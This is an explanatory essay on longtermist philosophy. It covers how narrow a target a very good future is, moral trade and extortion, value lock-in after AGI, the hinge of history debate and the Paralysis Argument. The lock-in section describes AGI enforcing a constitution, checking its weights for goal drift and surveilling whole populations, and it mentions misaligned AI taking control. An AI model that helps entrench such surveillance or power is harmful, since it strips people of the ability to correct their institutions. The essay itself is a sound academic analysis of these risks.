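Uncertainty between theories makes the conclusion less secure. In one of their examples, a person splits their credence equally among three theories: a linear one that values common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded ones that value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia counts as mostly great. They object that this method gives the linear theory less influence whenever astronomers find that the universe is bigger than previously thought, as happened in the 1920s. The alternatives they find more plausible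 give the linear theory more weight, but they call such comparisons between theories "very thorny". The target is probably narrow, though someone who leans towards bounded value and distrusts these comparisons could reasonably disagree.

### Whether people would agree on where to aim

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that a mostly-great future can be a narrow target without being nearly impossible to reach. Its example is powered flight, which is common because engineers set out to achieve it, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. The essay's arguments moved him closer to 10%, and further analysis brought him down to between 5% and 10%. These figures are personal judgements, but they show how much depends on whether people try to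 bring about a very good future.

The simplest way to reach a very good future would be for most powerful people to discover what is good and to want it. It is encouraging that people with very different outlooks already value health, prosperity and freedom, and that most societies have turned against slavery. In future, people may also have AI advisers that reason about ethics better than any human.

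Forethought doubts that this will be enough. People agree about health and money partly because both are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of them. People with different values can want similar things now but could want very different ones once they are able to pursue those values much further. Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide, because people today judge it by the values it gave them. Much of it happened because the victims of injustice protested and went on strike, which is impossible for chickens and for people who will exist only if someone decides to create them.

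Wealth may not solve the problem either. Today's billionaires give away little of their money, though we might expect people who already have every personal luxury to spend the rest on doing good. They donate about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the roughly $800 billion that their combined $16 trillion would produce at a 5% return.

A deeper difficulty is that it's unclear what "correct" means in ethics. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them alien, and people who learn them may not care. If there are none, the correct view for each person might be whatever that person would want after ideal reflection. But people would start from different places and reflect in different ways, so they would have little reason to reach exactly the same answer. Even two convinced hedonists could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain or computer produce them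 most efficiently.

This is a good argument against complete agreement, but how much agreement people need depends on how narrow the target is. If joint accounting is right, a rough consensus might be enough.

### The basin of attraction

A civilisation may only have to get close to a very good future to be drawn the rest of the way. In *Attractors and Values*, a mailing list post, Bostrom (1997) suggested that civilisations like ours may face only a few "tracks", which they are unlikely to leave once they are on them. As technology improves, people become better at getting what they want and at changing their own desires to suit their deeper ones. If influential people share only a few ultimate goals, there may be only a few places for civilisation to end up.

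None of those places has to be good. In Bostrom's illustration, one of two fanatical religions takes over the world and fills the cosmos with giant machines that spin inscriptions praising its god. He also lists involuntary annihilation as a plausible track.

Bostrom later suggested, more hopefully, that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best track. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this suggestion and takes it to mean, for example, that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%. It compares the idea to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets others escape. If Bostrom is right, very good futures are a narrow target, but many civilisations would still tend towards them. His suggestion would also support Maxipok, since a civilisation that avoided existential catastrophe would need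 little further help.

The essay replies by imagining an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. Competition and cultural evolution can't force the dictator to change, so the future depends on what the dictator happens to want. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. A dictator who expected moral arguments to be persuasive could even avoid hearing them, to protect existing plans.

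This shows that survival and great power don't guarantee a good result. It is less damaging to Bostrom's suggestion, which was about civilisations that are already sufficiently good, and a society under an immortal dictator may not qualify. But he then needs to explain what does qualify. If a civilisation must already care about finding out what is good, listen to criticism and prevent anyone from seizing total control, then one that qualifies may well keep improving, but reaching that condition would itself be a considerable achievement.

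### Trade and threats

A mostly-great future may not require everyone to agree. Forethought thinks the most likely route is for a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, to find the right moral view and bargain with everyone else. Similarly, a multi-millionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait might acquire most of them, despite controlling only a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

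Moral trade could work the same way. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the minority, and each group would get nearly everything it cares about. Groups can also share resources. For example, hedonists and people who value wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

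Bargains of this kind are much harder when both sides have linear theories. Each wants every galaxy, and each thinks the other would waste most of what it got. If the group with the right view starts with 10% of the resources and can find nothing useful to trade, the future will be worth about 10% of the best. Similar values don't necessarily help, because two groups that both value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

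Bargaining also creates opportunities for extortion. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over his resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on anything good, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. People with good values may be especially vulnerable, because they are less willing to make threats of their own.

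Carrying out even a few threats could be disastrous. With separate accounting, one bad star was enough to spoil the whole future. The damage can be large on a linear theory too, if bad things matter more than good ones. MacAskill tentatively gives bads such as suffering four to ten times as much weight as goods. Suppose the weight is ten, and people spend 5% of all resources on carrying out threats and use the other 95% perfectly. If the same resources produce equal amounts of bads and goods, the future is worth 0.95 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.45, less than half the value of the best future.

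Forethought therefore recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so has some downsides, but admits that it has not studied the problem closely. Researchers publish little about it, partly because spreading the idea could make threats more common. Until someone finds a reliable way to prevent them, it is hard to know whether bargaining between groups would make the future better or worse.

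If nobody aimed at what is good, reaching a very good future would take a remarkable coincidence. Self-interest has made the world much richer because trade usually benefits both sides. But creating extra happy people may not benefit anyone who already exists, and creating badly treated digital servants might benefit their owners.

### Aiming at the wrong point

A narrow target is thus a good reason not to drift, but it also makes overconfidence dangerous. The earlier society scored 80% on all ten factors and achieved 11% of the best total. A more ambitious government might raise nine of the factors to 100% by sacrificing the tenth, which it wrongly considers unimportant. If the tenth falls to 5%, the future is worth 5% of the best total, less than half of what the earlier society achieved.

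The mistake could be sincere. A government of hedonists might devote all its resources to producing bliss when knowledge and friendship also matter, or a government that valued achievement might waste resources that could have produced far more happiness. In either case, skill and determination would only take society further from the right goal.

MacAskill thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible future looks like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. He would prefer to aim for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society can still reach a near-best future. People who don't yet know which future is best can correct their mistakes only while their choices remain reversible.

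## How the future could be settled early

Political choices have mostly stayed reversible because nobody has had the means to make them permanent. Rulers die, their heirs choose different policies, and neighbours invade. Some writers think technology could remove these obstacles within the lifetimes of people now alive. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains in detail how this might happen. The paper defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

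### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as a sharp drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Human extinction would count, and so would independent groups leaving to settle space in different directions, if nobody could ever coordinate them again. The researchers worry most about global value lock-in, after which powerful actors are very unlikely ever to adopt values from outside a small set.

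Toby Ord defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. Citizens designed to dislike a reform, for example, might be able to carry it out but never do so. They admit that their own definition treats a dictator's rash decree the same way as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and would still listen to a new argument.

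In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay for Forethought, MacAskill prefers a looser idea with no sharp boundary. An effect shows persistent path-dependence if it meets three conditions:

- it could easily have failed to occur if history had gone differently;
- it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole lifespan;
- it predictably changes the expected value of the far future.

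Tarsney's orbiting teapot fails the last condition.

MacAskill disputes the common assumption that only extinction meets all three. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the region would stay empty in only 25% of cases (0.5 × 0.5). If the replacements were as good as humanity in expectation, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it first appears. Anyone who values it more highly must judge that a human civilisation would be better than its replacement. MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone could make that judgement but not compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

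### Institutions that enforce themselves

Suppose that one government, company or alliance dominates the world after the invention of AGI and wants its constitution to last indefinitely. Forethought describes how it could proceed:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AGI the power to enforce it, perhaps by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in unclear cases.
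3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) in many places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the systems doing the daily work have kept their original goals as they learned.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

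Storage is the easiest part. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong by the next check, a majority vote among three copies has about a 1 in 3,400 chance of being wrong, and a vote among five has about a 1 in 100,000 chance. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies need to be far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteor can hit them all.

Giving an AI the intended goals in the first place is harder, and nobody can yet do it reliably. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only an easier version of the task, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. If even that version proves too hard, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control rather than a return to ordinary politics.

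The AI must also keep its goals while it learns. Error correction protects stored data, but the AI could still change its values after correctly processing a new argument. The institution could give a hard case to several fresh copies of the original AI, tell each the facts in a different order, and compare their verdicts. As a more extreme measure, it could forbid philosophy and halt technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about storage and outside threats solid but are less certain about alignment and drift. Overall, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, unless aliens intervene.

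Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. One extreme method would be to replace the entire population with loyal AI systems, and a less drastic one would be to assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After two decades at the slowest of those rates, the bill would be about $19 trillion a year, and AGI would probably have made the world much richer. Less surveillance might also be enough, since the institution mainly has to stop people from building weapons powerful enough to threaten it or leaving to found a rival civilisation in space.

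A single country could lock in its own constitution without dominating the world, if it kept a share of global power. Two countries could also build their armies to obey a treaty between them. Each would need to be able to inspect the other's AI systems and confirm that they really had the treaty as their goal.

### Rulers who don't die and heirs who don't rebel

Death has always limited how long a ruler's values can last. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. To escape that limit, a ruler would need a way to copy minds or stop ageing, and would have to keep both his values and his power.

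Long life might not be enough to keep a regime stable. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if ageing were eliminated. They also point out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness, and a government made up of such copies might be unstable. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Immortality would probably matter most for regimes that had already dealt with the threat of coups.

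Even rulers who died could still choose what their successors want. Forethought expects most future beings to be AI systems, whose makers will be able to choose their preferences, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator whose subjects sincerely loved the regime would not need to spy on them. Fixing values this way requires precise control over what new minds value and enough control over who makes them, but it doesn't require a dictator. If moral progress depends on each generation growing up with somewhat different views, well-meaning parents could end it by making sure their children agreed with them.

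People might also edit their own beliefs and desires. A religious zealot could choose to become so certain of their faith that no later evidence could change it. Someone else might adopt a preference to obey a particular teacher and to keep that preference. This would require the ability to edit beliefs and desires precisely, and people would have to want to do it, perhaps under social pressure to prove their loyalty. It would shape the long run only if the people who edited themselves also held power for a very long time.

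### A world with fewer surprises

New technology has often upset old social arrangements. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This source of change would end if civilisation reached technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which it has made all the major inventions. That assumes the number of important discoveries is limited. A regime might be secure before then if it was already far stronger than everyone else, because no new invention would be likely to give an opponent enough of an advantage, and better forecasting would help the regime to avoid mistakes.

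Concentrated global power would also remove competition as a source of change. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it, but a world government would have no outside rivals. Global power would produce lock-in only if its holders wanted to keep it, and a dictator could reflect, change course or step down. Forethought thinks this unlikely, because a dictator would never have to hear opposing views, and because people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than most to be sadists or psychopaths.

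Many separate powers could also make their division of territory permanent if each could easily defend what it held. This might happen in space. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach. If settled star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets there first can keep them, and a "finders keepers" rule or an auction could permanently decide who owns nearly everything.

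Defence has to keep its advantage even once technology can improve no further. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders, until attackers found ways to overcome them. In response to MacAskill's summary of his Forethought essay, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, one reader asked whether immortal powers with conflicting values would fight for ever, so that natural selection would continue on a longer timescale. Strong defences are the best reason to expect otherwise, but nobody knows whether the physics of space warfare will allow them.

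### Turning ten years into millions

A regime doesn't need all these technologies from the start if it can reach what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a new world government might at first be able to secure power for only ten years. They could then use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. Their rule could become practically irreversible long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

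Suppose the regime has a 10% chance of failing at each stage. It then has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which take 10,230 years, and a 12% chance of surviving 20, which take about ten million. If it faced a 10% risk every decade instead, its chance of lasting 10,230 years would be about 10⁻⁴⁷. To have a good chance of lasting forever, the regime must also reduce the risk from each stage to the next. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81%. Tarsney's model of washing out uses a constant yearly rate of cancelling events, which a regime like this would lower.

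MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have achieved something similar. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries as the country grew more powerful. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and helps create a world order in which AI enforces liberal institutions, the founders will have steered the long-run future in a direction they would have preferred.

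The example shows how influence can build up, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can plan for it. The founders could not have foreseen AI, and their success would depend on the outcome of a contest still under way. We also remember them because their constitution survived, while many people who wrote short-lived constitutions are forgotten.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. For example, suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability, which gives a variance of 0.25. If this century's events moved the probability of the good outcome to either 79% or 21%, the variance would fall to about 0.17, a reduction of about a third.

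MacAskill published the estimate in August 2025 and supported it with AI forecasts from that time. The forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI, under one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI progress, would begin within ten years.

Some forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

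Experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait, though for a broader milestone. Their median forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human (Lee 2026, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*).

Recent evidence suggests that forecasts of this kind have underestimated how fast AI would advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Nearly everyone had expected less progress than occurred, and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most.

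Even with a perfect forecast of AGI, we could not predict when lock-in will happen, because someone powerful must also want it and achieve it. Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in is feasible and say much less about how likely it is. They do argue that if civilisation has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the probability is 63% within a thousand years but only about 10% within a century. The case for lock-in this century rests much more heavily on AI. In the *Existential Choices Symposium*, an online discussion whose invited guests included MacAskill and Mogensen, participants disagreed about whether lock-in this century is more likely than extinction.

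### Reasons to doubt that anything will last

MacAskill has compared society to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls several parts of this picture contentious, including the idea that history is malleable early on and becomes rigid later. Past attempts at permanence, such as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after 12 years, give that idea little support.

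Finnveden and colleagues reply that past regimes fell for identifiable reasons, such as invasion, the death of leaders, disruptive technology and rebellion, and that a dominant power with loyal AI might face none of them. This is a fair answer to the claim that history proves lock-in impossible. But they don't show that the list is complete, and over a million years a regime could fall for a reason that isn't on it.

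Some actions in history have had very lasting effects, but many of them were destructive. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It may be much easier to remove a set of values permanently than to preserve one.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality produces stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". He also argues that immortality doesn't lead to world domination, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument depends on a single AI suddenly becoming far more powerful than everyone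 else, which he considers unlikely. He adds that any power that took over the Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

The point about decay is strong against ordinary organisations, which can't restore their founders from a backup. It is weaker against an institution that can, though regular resets would make it harder for that institution to adapt. The point about aliens matters less, because a change that lasted a billion years would still far exceed the 80 million years that Tarsney's most demanding case required.

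Some supporters of the idea have also found the argument thin. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing technical detail, but whether people will choose to build such institutions is still largely a matter of judgement.

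### Whether this is the most influential time in history

If lock-in is close, people alive today may have more influence over the long run than almost anyone who comes after them. Derek Parfit expressed a similar view in 2011, writing that "we live during the hinge of history" and that humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries.

MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that a precise version of the hinge-of-history claim is quite unlikely to be true. He measures how influential a time is by the expected good that someone can do by spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it. At a real return of 5%, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so altruists who care about the long run should save their money for later generations unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

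His main argument begins with a base rate. Before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten million, whereas a typical successful medical trial might provide a factor of three.

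Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is astronomically improbable, but we believe our eyes when we see one. MacAskill says the hinge claim, that we live at the most important moment ever, is more like finding the cards in perfect order. That should make us suspect that nobody shuffled them, and people who conclude that the hinge claim is true should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning. He cites Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China and called the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The dynasty collapsed about 15 years after unification, but Li Si wasn't entirely wrong, since emperors continued to rule China, with interruptions, until 1912.

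MacAskill also argues from the long-term improvement in knowledge and values. An educated European in 1600 believed in werewolves, approved of torture and knew nothing of the risks that threaten humanity's survival. We would prefer that person to have passed their money on to us, and our descendants may feel the same about our money. He accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. Humanity still lives on a single planet, where one group can reach everyone else, and the economy is growing at a rate that can't continue. If it grew at just 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But he thinks these facts apply about as well to the next few thousand years as to the present.

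Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's claim differs from Parfit's. MacAskill's version assumes that an astronomical number of people will live, so if we knew it was true, we would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Parfit thought the present was decisive because humanity might not survive it. If we assume only that the expected number of people is astronomical, the chance of being among the most influential million is the average of 1/N, where N is the number of people in millions. This is not the same as 1 divided by the average of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the average of 1/N is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is 13 orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure.

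This correction supports the claim that we live in a time of unusual danger. It gives less support to the claim that people alive today will fix the values of a vast civilisation, because nearly all of the increase comes from the case where no such civilisation exists.

Mogensen also finds the argument from the trend unclear. It depends on distinguishing spending from investing, yet MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investing and seems to count efforts to change a society's values as spending. And if the good people can do by investing has risen as fast as the good they can do by spending, the trend is no reason to wait.

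MacAskill's more recent estimate seems to conflict with his earlier scepticism. At most three centuries can each remove a third of today's variance, so if this century is one of them, it is among the most decisive from now on. The two positions can be reconciled because he distinguishes a pivotal time from an influential one. A hunter-gatherer who could unknowingly have changed all of later history lived at a pivotal time but had little influence in MacAskill's sense, because she couldn't have known what to do. The same may be true of people today. Base rates are a good reason to distrust confident claims about our own importance, but they don't help us decide what to do if the evidence for an approaching lock-in keeps getting stronger.

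### What permanence would preserve

Without some lock-in, the effects of most attempts to improve the far future would probably fade. If powerful people are about to lock in the rights of digital minds or the ownership of the stars, a modest change to their decisions could last as long as civilisation does, and their errors would last just as long.

Refusing to lock in anything is not clearly safer. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from taking over for good. They suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. But Hanson warns that any central power strong enough to protect reflection and limit competition between values would also be strong enough to impose its own values.

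The US founders wrote a constitution in 1787 that protected slavery. Ending slavery took a civil war and an amendment. If the founders could have left an incorruptible AI to enforce their original text, it would have preserved slavery too.

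## The argument that we should do as little as possible

Most of the harm that people cause over the centuries is harm they could not have foreseen. Someone anxious to avoid causing harm might therefore decide to do as little as possible, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that some very common moral beliefs require this. They call this the Paralysis Argument.

They offer the argument as a reduction to absurdity: they don't accept its conclusion, and use it to show that something is wrong with the non-consequentialist beliefs that lead to it. Non-consequentialists deny that outcomes alone make acts right or wrong. Many are deontologists, who think there are constraints on what people may do to others, even for the sake of a better outcome.

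### From buying milk to sitting still

Southan, in *Summary*, a plain-language guide to the paper, breaks the argument into six assumptions. In a slightly different order, they are:

1. Everyday acts have a great many unforeseeable effects, because they change who is born. In the long run these effects matter far more than the ones people can foresee.
2. Doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philosophers call this the doctrine of doing and allowing.
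3. The reasons against harming people outweigh the reasons to benefit them by the same amount. This is the harm-benefit asymmetry.
4. Bringing about a benefit is no better than allowing someone to receive it.
5. Nothing suggests that an act's unforeseen benefits outnumber its unforeseen harms.
6. Someone who stays still merely allows whatever happens afterwards.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the reasoning with the Dice of Fortuna, a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. Nobody knows how many sides they have. A player who shakes the box wins $1, but a roll below the average saves a life and any other roll kills someone. Killing is more likely because a roll equal to the average also kills (two ordinary dice would kill 58% of the time). Even with equal odds, most non-consequentialists would refuse to play, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving one person makes up for the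 chance of killing another. A trip to the supermarket for milk is much the same gamble, since it brings a small benefit and could also lead to someone being saved or killed.

The driver has no idea whether going out or staying at home makes a particular early death 200 years from now more likely. If she goes out and the death results, she has done harm, whereas if she stays at home and it happens, she has only allowed harm. So the possibility of that death gives her a reason to stay at home, and the possibility of an unforeseen benefit gives her no equally strong reason to go out. The same reasoning applies to every other unforeseeable effect.

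### Why the argument needs both asymmetries

In Rescue, a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver is racing to save five people from the tide, but someone is walking on the only path that will get her there in time. Most people think she may not run that person over. The philosopher Shelly Kagan points out that the doctrine of doing and allowing can't explain why, because driving on does harm but also actively saves the five. To condemn it, we also have to hold that doing harm counts for more than doing good.

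A small calculation shows what each asymmetry contributes. Suppose an act causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others. If harm done counts double and everything else counts once, acting scores −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000. Staying still means allowing 1,000 people to live and another 1,000 to die, which scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. Without either one of the asymmetries, the difference disappears:

| What counts double | Acting | Staying still |
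|---|---|---|
| Only harm done (both asymmetries hold) | −1,000 | 0 |
| All harm, done or allowed (no doctrine of doing and allowing) | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Harm done and benefits done (no harm-benefit asymmetry) | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, doing good is better than allowing it. MacAskill and Mogensen reject that idea with a case called Medicine, in which you can use the only vial of a drug to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the five be saved. Anyone who condemns driving on in Rescue thinks that killing one person is worse than letting five die. But if doing good had the same extra weight over allowing it, saving one person yourself would be better than letting someone else save five.

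Rescue also suggests that doubling the weight of deaths we cause is not enough. If one killing outweighs five deaths allowed, the act that causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000 others scores below −4,000.

Doing good doesn't obviously reduce the unforeseen harm you cause. Saving a child's life makes you responsible for everything the child later causes, and so for far more unforeseen harm than if you had stayed at home. Retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah wouldn't solve the problem either, because buying it, stocking it and travelling there would all disturb the world. Nye (2014) argues in *Chaos and Constraints* that even a hermit who only tended his garden would do unforeseen harm. He concludes that constraints on harming would forbid the acts that keep us alive, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that such constraints exist.

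### Harm that nobody foresees or intends

An obvious reply is that people aren't responsible for effects they can't foresee. The philosopher James Lenman thinks we should ordinarily disregard such effects. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "unforeseeable" could mean. If it meant "not certain", people could endanger others as recklessly as they liked. If it meant "less probable than some fixed threshold", we would get the wrong answer in a case they call Button. Pressing a button will bring you a modest benefit, and the chance that it kills one person is just below the threshold. Then you learn that it would instead kill a million people, with the same probability. That should make you reconsider, so no single threshold can work for harms of every size.

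A simpler problem with the reply is that the driver can foresee that her trip will harm someone, even if she can't foresee whom. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, compares her to a person who pours an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn poisonous. That person has a strong reason not to pour it, even without knowing who will drink the water or when.

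Perhaps constraints apply only to harm that people intend, or use as a means to their ends. This is a version of the doctrine of double effect, and the blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) credits David O'Brien with suggesting it as an answer to the argument. On this view, the driver, who intends only to buy milk, violates no constraint. But the post concedes that most deontologists also want to forbid running over one person on the way to saving five, even though that death is a side effect.

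Nye gives a more damaging example, in which five people are dying of organ failure. You can save them by cutting up one healthy person for organs, or by driving over four people trapped on the road to the pharmacy. If constraints cover only intended harm, you should kill the four, just to avoid intending to harm the one.

The blog post also suggests that we object most strongly to harm when we can see or touch the victim. Distant, anonymous victims don't provoke this reaction, which may be why the conclusion of the Paralysis Argument seems so absurd. But if vividness is no good reason to count some harms more than others, deontologists can't use it to justify the constraints they want to keep.

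### Other people's choices and long causal chains

A shopping trip harms people mostly through the choices of others, such as a careless motorist who would otherwise never have been born. MacAskill and Mogensen deny that this excuses the shopper. In the Arms Trader case, a brutal dictator offers to buy your weapons, and you know that a competitor will supply them if you refuse. You should still refuse. They explain this by the doctrine of doing and allowing, because a seller takes an active part in the murders even though other people commit them.

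Another suggestion is that the causal chain is too convoluted. The philosopher Fiona Woollard thinks an agent does harm only if every link between the behaviour and the harm is of the right kind. For example, a link usually qualifies if it consists in something being the case, but many links that consist in something not being the case don't. If each of 10,000 links independently had a 99.9% chance of qualifying, the chance that all of them qualified would be only about 1 in 22,000. A shopper would then almost never count as having done the distant harm.

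The reply to this is a thought experiment called Mystery Box, in which a stage magician invites you to press a button on an enormous box. Nobody knows how the machine inside works, only that it has millions of parts and that, when it finishes, the person in the middle of the front row will be dead. If you press the button, you have killed that person, regardless of how many causal links connect the press to the death or what they are like. Nye makes the same point with a driver who must run over one of two platforms. Running over the first crushes one person directly, while running over the second crushes four people through an elaborate contraption. It would be ridiculous to kill three more people because the mechanism was longer.

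These cases show that acting through a middleman or a complicated machine doesn't automatically excuse anyone. They are weaker evidence about the driver, because the arms trader and the person at the button both know what kind of harm their act leads to. The driver has no more reason to expect any particular death if she goes out than if she stays at home.

A reader commenting on *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, usefully distinguishes two senses of "cause". In the first, every event causes everything that later depends on it. We use the second when we say that carbon emissions caused a flood, meaning that they made such floods more likely. In this second sense, a trip to buy milk doesn't cause a car crash a century later.

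### Victims who would otherwise not exist

On one account of harm, an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it, so it can't harm anyone who would never have existed without it. A shopping trip eventually changes which people are born, until nobody alive would have existed without it. On this account, the trip can't harm anyone from then on.

MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many deontologists reject this account. They add that the first victims would mostly be people who would have existed anyway, and that it would take hundreds or thousands of years before no such people were left. That timescale fits badly with Wiblin and Harris's estimate of 100 or perhaps 200 years, but a trip could still kill many people in that shorter time.

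This is the weakest of the objections. It would excuse someone who buried a bomb set to explode in 300 years, because burying it would have changed who was alive by then.

### Whether staying still is harmless

The argument also assumes that people who sit still merely allow what follows, which isn't always true. In Earthquake, a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a tremor throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay there, you kill her rather than merely allow her to die.

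Under Bennett's general test, you made an outcome happen if the weakest fact about your behaviour needed to explain it rules out most of the ways you could have moved. Otherwise, you allowed it. Keeping perfectly still rules out nearly every way of moving, and the exact course of later history would depend on it. So by this test, a person who sits at home makes that history happen just as much as one who goes shopping.

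MacAskill and Mogensen answer that you could make a whole history happen while merely allowing each event in it. Suppose that sitting still leads to three events, and that every alternative leads to only two of them, with each possible pair following from a third of the alternatives. All three events happen together only if you sit still, but each one would also have happened under two thirds of the alternatives. They admit that this is hard to understand.

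It is also hard to reconcile with their own premises. If almost any movement would eventually cause an almost entirely different set of people to be born, then the existence of each person born two centuries from now depends on your staying still about as much as the whole course of history does.

Their other answer is that Bennett's test is wrong. In Explosion, Henry lies daydreaming in a sealed room while dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off a bomb that kills Bill. By Bennett's test, Henry killed Bill, but it seems more natural to say he let Bill die. The philosopher Warren Quinn added that Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people if he doesn't move. Surely Henry may keep still to save the five. Since people normally may not kill one person to save five, his keeping still can't be an ordinary killing.

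That is a good reply to Bennett, but it doesn't explain what makes Earthquake different. MacAskill and Mogensen also say they are not fully confident that their argument favours immobility. If it doesn't, they expect the argument to require something almost as bleak, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan.

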